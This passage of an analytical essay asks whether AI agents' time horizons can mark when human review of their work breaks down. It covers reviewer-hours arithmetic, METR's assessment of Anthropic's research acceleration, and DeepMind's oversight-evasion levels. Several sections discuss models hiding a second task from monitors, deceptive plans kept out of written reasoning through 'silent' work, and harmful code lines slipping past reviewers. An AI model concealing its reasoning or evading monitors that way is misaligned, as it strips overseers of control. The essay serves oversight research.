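Agents usually work faster than people, so they would probably finish more than one task in that week. If each agent works five times as fast as a person and runs day and night, it does 840 hours of human work a week (5 × 168). Twenty agents do 16,800 hours of work, which takes 1,680 hours to check, enough to occupy 42 full-time reviewers.

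The calculation for the busier agents doesn't use the length of the tasks. Each agent could finish about ten 80-hour tasks or 105 eight-hour tasks, and the checking would take 1,680 hours either way. As long as *k* is constant,

reviewer hours per week = *k* × number of agents × speed of each agent × hours each agent runs

so the time horizon has no direct effect on the amount of checking. It matters if people respond to longer horizons by running more agents, or if *k* itself depends on the length of the task.

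*k* could plausibly change in either direction. Some long tasks end in a result that is quick to check, such as the factors of a large number. For others, a reviewer has to understand how the parts fit together, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and 20 parts in 190. The table starts from an eight-hour task that takes 48 minutes to check and compares three invented ways checking time could grow.

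| Length of task | Checking time if the result is equally quick to check | Checking time if *k* stays at 0.1 | Checking time if *k* grows with the length of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 40 hours | 0.8 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| 80 hours | 0.8 hours | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| 160 hours | 0.8 hours | 16 hours | 320 hours |

An hour-based threshold makes sense only for work like that in the last column, where checking an 80-hour task takes as long as doing it, and checking a longer task takes longer than doing it. A company would gain nothing by delegating such a task and then checking it carefully. If most real work were like this, oversight would become impractical somewhere below 80 hours. For the other kinds of work in the table, no task length is a natural limit.

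METR's November 2025 assessment includes a rough value for *k*, based on judgement rather than measurement. It says that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail likely takes more than 10% of the time a person would have needed to write it, "at least in some areas". Researchers could measure *k* by planting known errors in AI work on tasks of different lengths and timing how long reviewers take to find a set share of them. The reviewers would need to have different amounts of experience, for the reason the Witten example illustrates.

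METR used its estimate to argue that a tenfold speedup was unlikely. If careful review takes more than a tenth of the time that writing took, an engineer who reviews everything can't become ten times as productive, however fast the agents are. In general, if review takes a fraction *k* of the writing time, a person can check at most 1/*k* times as much work as they could have written. They can exceed that limit only by finding a faster way to check, passing some of the checking to someone or something else, or leaving part of the work unchecked.

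Anthropic's engineers may not be far from this limit. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it and the engineer directing and reviewing. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week writing code. Eight times as much would have taken 160 hours to write, so reviewing it takes 16 hours a week if *k* is 0.1 and 32 hours if *k* is 0.2. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. But reviewers still have to read the extra code, even if it adds little.

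### Horizons on work that is easy to score

METR's main tasks reveal little about *k* because a program scores them. Checking a result takes seconds of computing time and almost no human effort, whether the task took a person ten minutes or ten hours. This makes it practical to run hundreds of attempts, but it also means that METR's horizons cover the work where people have the least reason to worry about oversight.

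METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks from an earlier study of developers. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. A time horizon based on whether an experienced programmer would accept the code would therefore have been much shorter than one based on the tests. It would also have taken more work to measure, because someone would have had to read every attempt.

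Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Time horizons could then rise steeply while models improved much more slowly at the work that overseers find hardest to judge. Slower improvement wouldn't necessarily make oversight of that work easier, because a model can write a mediocre research plan that still sounds convincing.

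Time horizons also don't separate work that a model reasons through in writing from work that it does silently. Testers could measure the difference by running the same tasks with written reasoning switched off. Suppose a model has a 20-hour horizon when it can write out its reasoning and a five-minute "silent horizon" when it can't. Any elaborate plan to deceive its overseers would probably have to appear in the written reasoning, where a monitor might find it. If the silent horizon grew to several hours, that protection would be much weaker. The silent horizon is likely to matter more as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.2.

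METR has begun to measure monitoring on its timed tasks. A progress report (METR, 2026) describes experiments in which one model watched an agent for signs that it was pursuing a hidden second task alongside the assigned one. METR measured how detection varied with the relative strength of the two models, and how much access to the agent's reasoning helped the monitor. Such results are much closer to *D(c)* than a time horizon is, because they measure how often an overseer notices something wrong.

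### Converting errors in hours to errors in months

Suppose that an hour-based threshold did exist for some kind of work. The errors in time horizons can be very large, but they matter less for predicting a date because horizons grow so fast. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow tenfold a year. That is one doubling every 3.6 months (12 / log₂ 10), so

error in months = 3.6 × log₂(error as a factor)

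The table applies this to some of the errors and disagreements in the measurements.

| Source of the difference | Factor | Difference in months |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible systematic error in the human times | 2.3 | 4 |
| GPT-5's 50% horizon compared with its 80% horizon | 5.5 | 9 |
| Top of the range for Opus 4.6 compared with the bottom | 12.5 | 13 |
| Predicted 80% horizon compared with OpenAI's internal data | 33 | 18 |

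An error by a factor of 2.3 could make the date up to about four months too early or too late. The factor of 33 comes from Naam's comparison of benchmark predictions with real work at OpenAI. If the threshold applies to real work, a chart based on benchmarks would place it about a year and a half too early. An early warning is safer than a late one, but developers may stop taking it seriously if nothing seems to go wrong for 18 months.

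These figures assume that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The 33-fold increase would take about 35 months if the doubling time returned to seven months, and about nine if progress became twice as fast as it is now. Eighteen months is also long enough for Anthropic to release seven more models at the rate of its last release, since Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

Outsiders also learn about new models late. METR's forecast allowed 60 days for internal use, and at the current pace time horizons grow by a factof about 1.5 in that time. A company might use a model internally for longer than that or never release it.

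The threshold itself is the largest uncertainty. If someone believed that reviewers would lose track of a certain kind of work once tasks reached somewhere between 20 and 2,000 hours, the range would span a factor of 100, or two years of growth in models' time horizons. Measuring the reviewers might narrow this range, but better measurements of the models wouldn't.

### Thresholds based on the speed of progress

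Anthropic's current policy uses a threshold that isn't stated in hours. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. The company will treat AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions are met:

1. Overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
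2. The plausible cause is AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The company had given METR unusual access to its internal data from August to October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

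METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

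METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

These conclusions are hard for others to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Scores for internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

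Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but METR and Anthropic use different baselines. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, while METR's earlier period, according to Brinsa, included a relatively slow stretch for the company. The speedup could be smaller than 1.9 if measured against Anthropic's fastest earlier period.

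Anthropic's statements show how much can depend on a small difference around a cutoff. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

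Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of progress, so a company could cross it while its reviewers were still catching nearly everything. The threshold matters for oversight because faster progress leaves reviewers less time to adapt. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so, like time horizons, it is a limited guide to work that is hard to check.

### What a tenfold speedup would mean for reviewers

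Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each used to contribute half of all progress. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

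Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, these matter equally, so

speed of algorithmic progress = √(speed of labour × speed of experiments)

If the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up four to nine times, the square of two to three. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labour over time. Cotra therefore puts the current speedup at perhaps ten times, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

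In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and other estimates from 2026 are far lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that AI had sped up labour by about 1.55 times. In July, Kwa (2026) used the eightfold increase in merged code to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, although some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Models improved between these estimates, but not obviously by enough to explain the whole difference.

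If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers have probably stopped examining part of the work in detail, or left part of the checking to AI. With *k* at 0.1, reviewing everything in detail would take all of a researcher's time at ten times the speed, and more time than the researcher has at 12 times. METR estimated that detailed review of code takes more than 10% of the writing time, at least in some areas.

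AI could speed up research without weakening oversight. Researchers may save much of their time on tasks that need little checking, such as setting up experiments, and many experiments are easy to repeat if something looks wrong. AI reviewers may also be good enough for routine code. The companies could measure oversight directly by reporting what share of AI-written code a person reads before anyone uses it, how long the reading takes, and how many planted errors the readers find. Those numbers would be more informative about oversight than a time horizon or a rate of acceleration.

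### A threshold based on escaping oversight

Google DeepMind comes closest to stating a threshold in terms of oversight. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines two "instrumental reasoning" levels. A model reaches level 1 if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. It reaches level 2 if the company still can't rule this out when an automated monitor reads the model's written reasoning.

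These levels depend on the safeguards as well as the model. A better monitor could keep the same model below level 2, just as better tools raise the oversight threshold. The levels cover only concealment, so a model below both could still make unintentional mistakes that no reviewer recognises. The company also has to test for stealth, and outside reviewers found that its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro were weak evidence that the model lacked this ability.

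A model's time horizon is a poor guide to when it will reach either level. A program may take months to write, but a skilled person could need only a few minutes to hide a harmful line in it, and a reviewer could need days to find that line.
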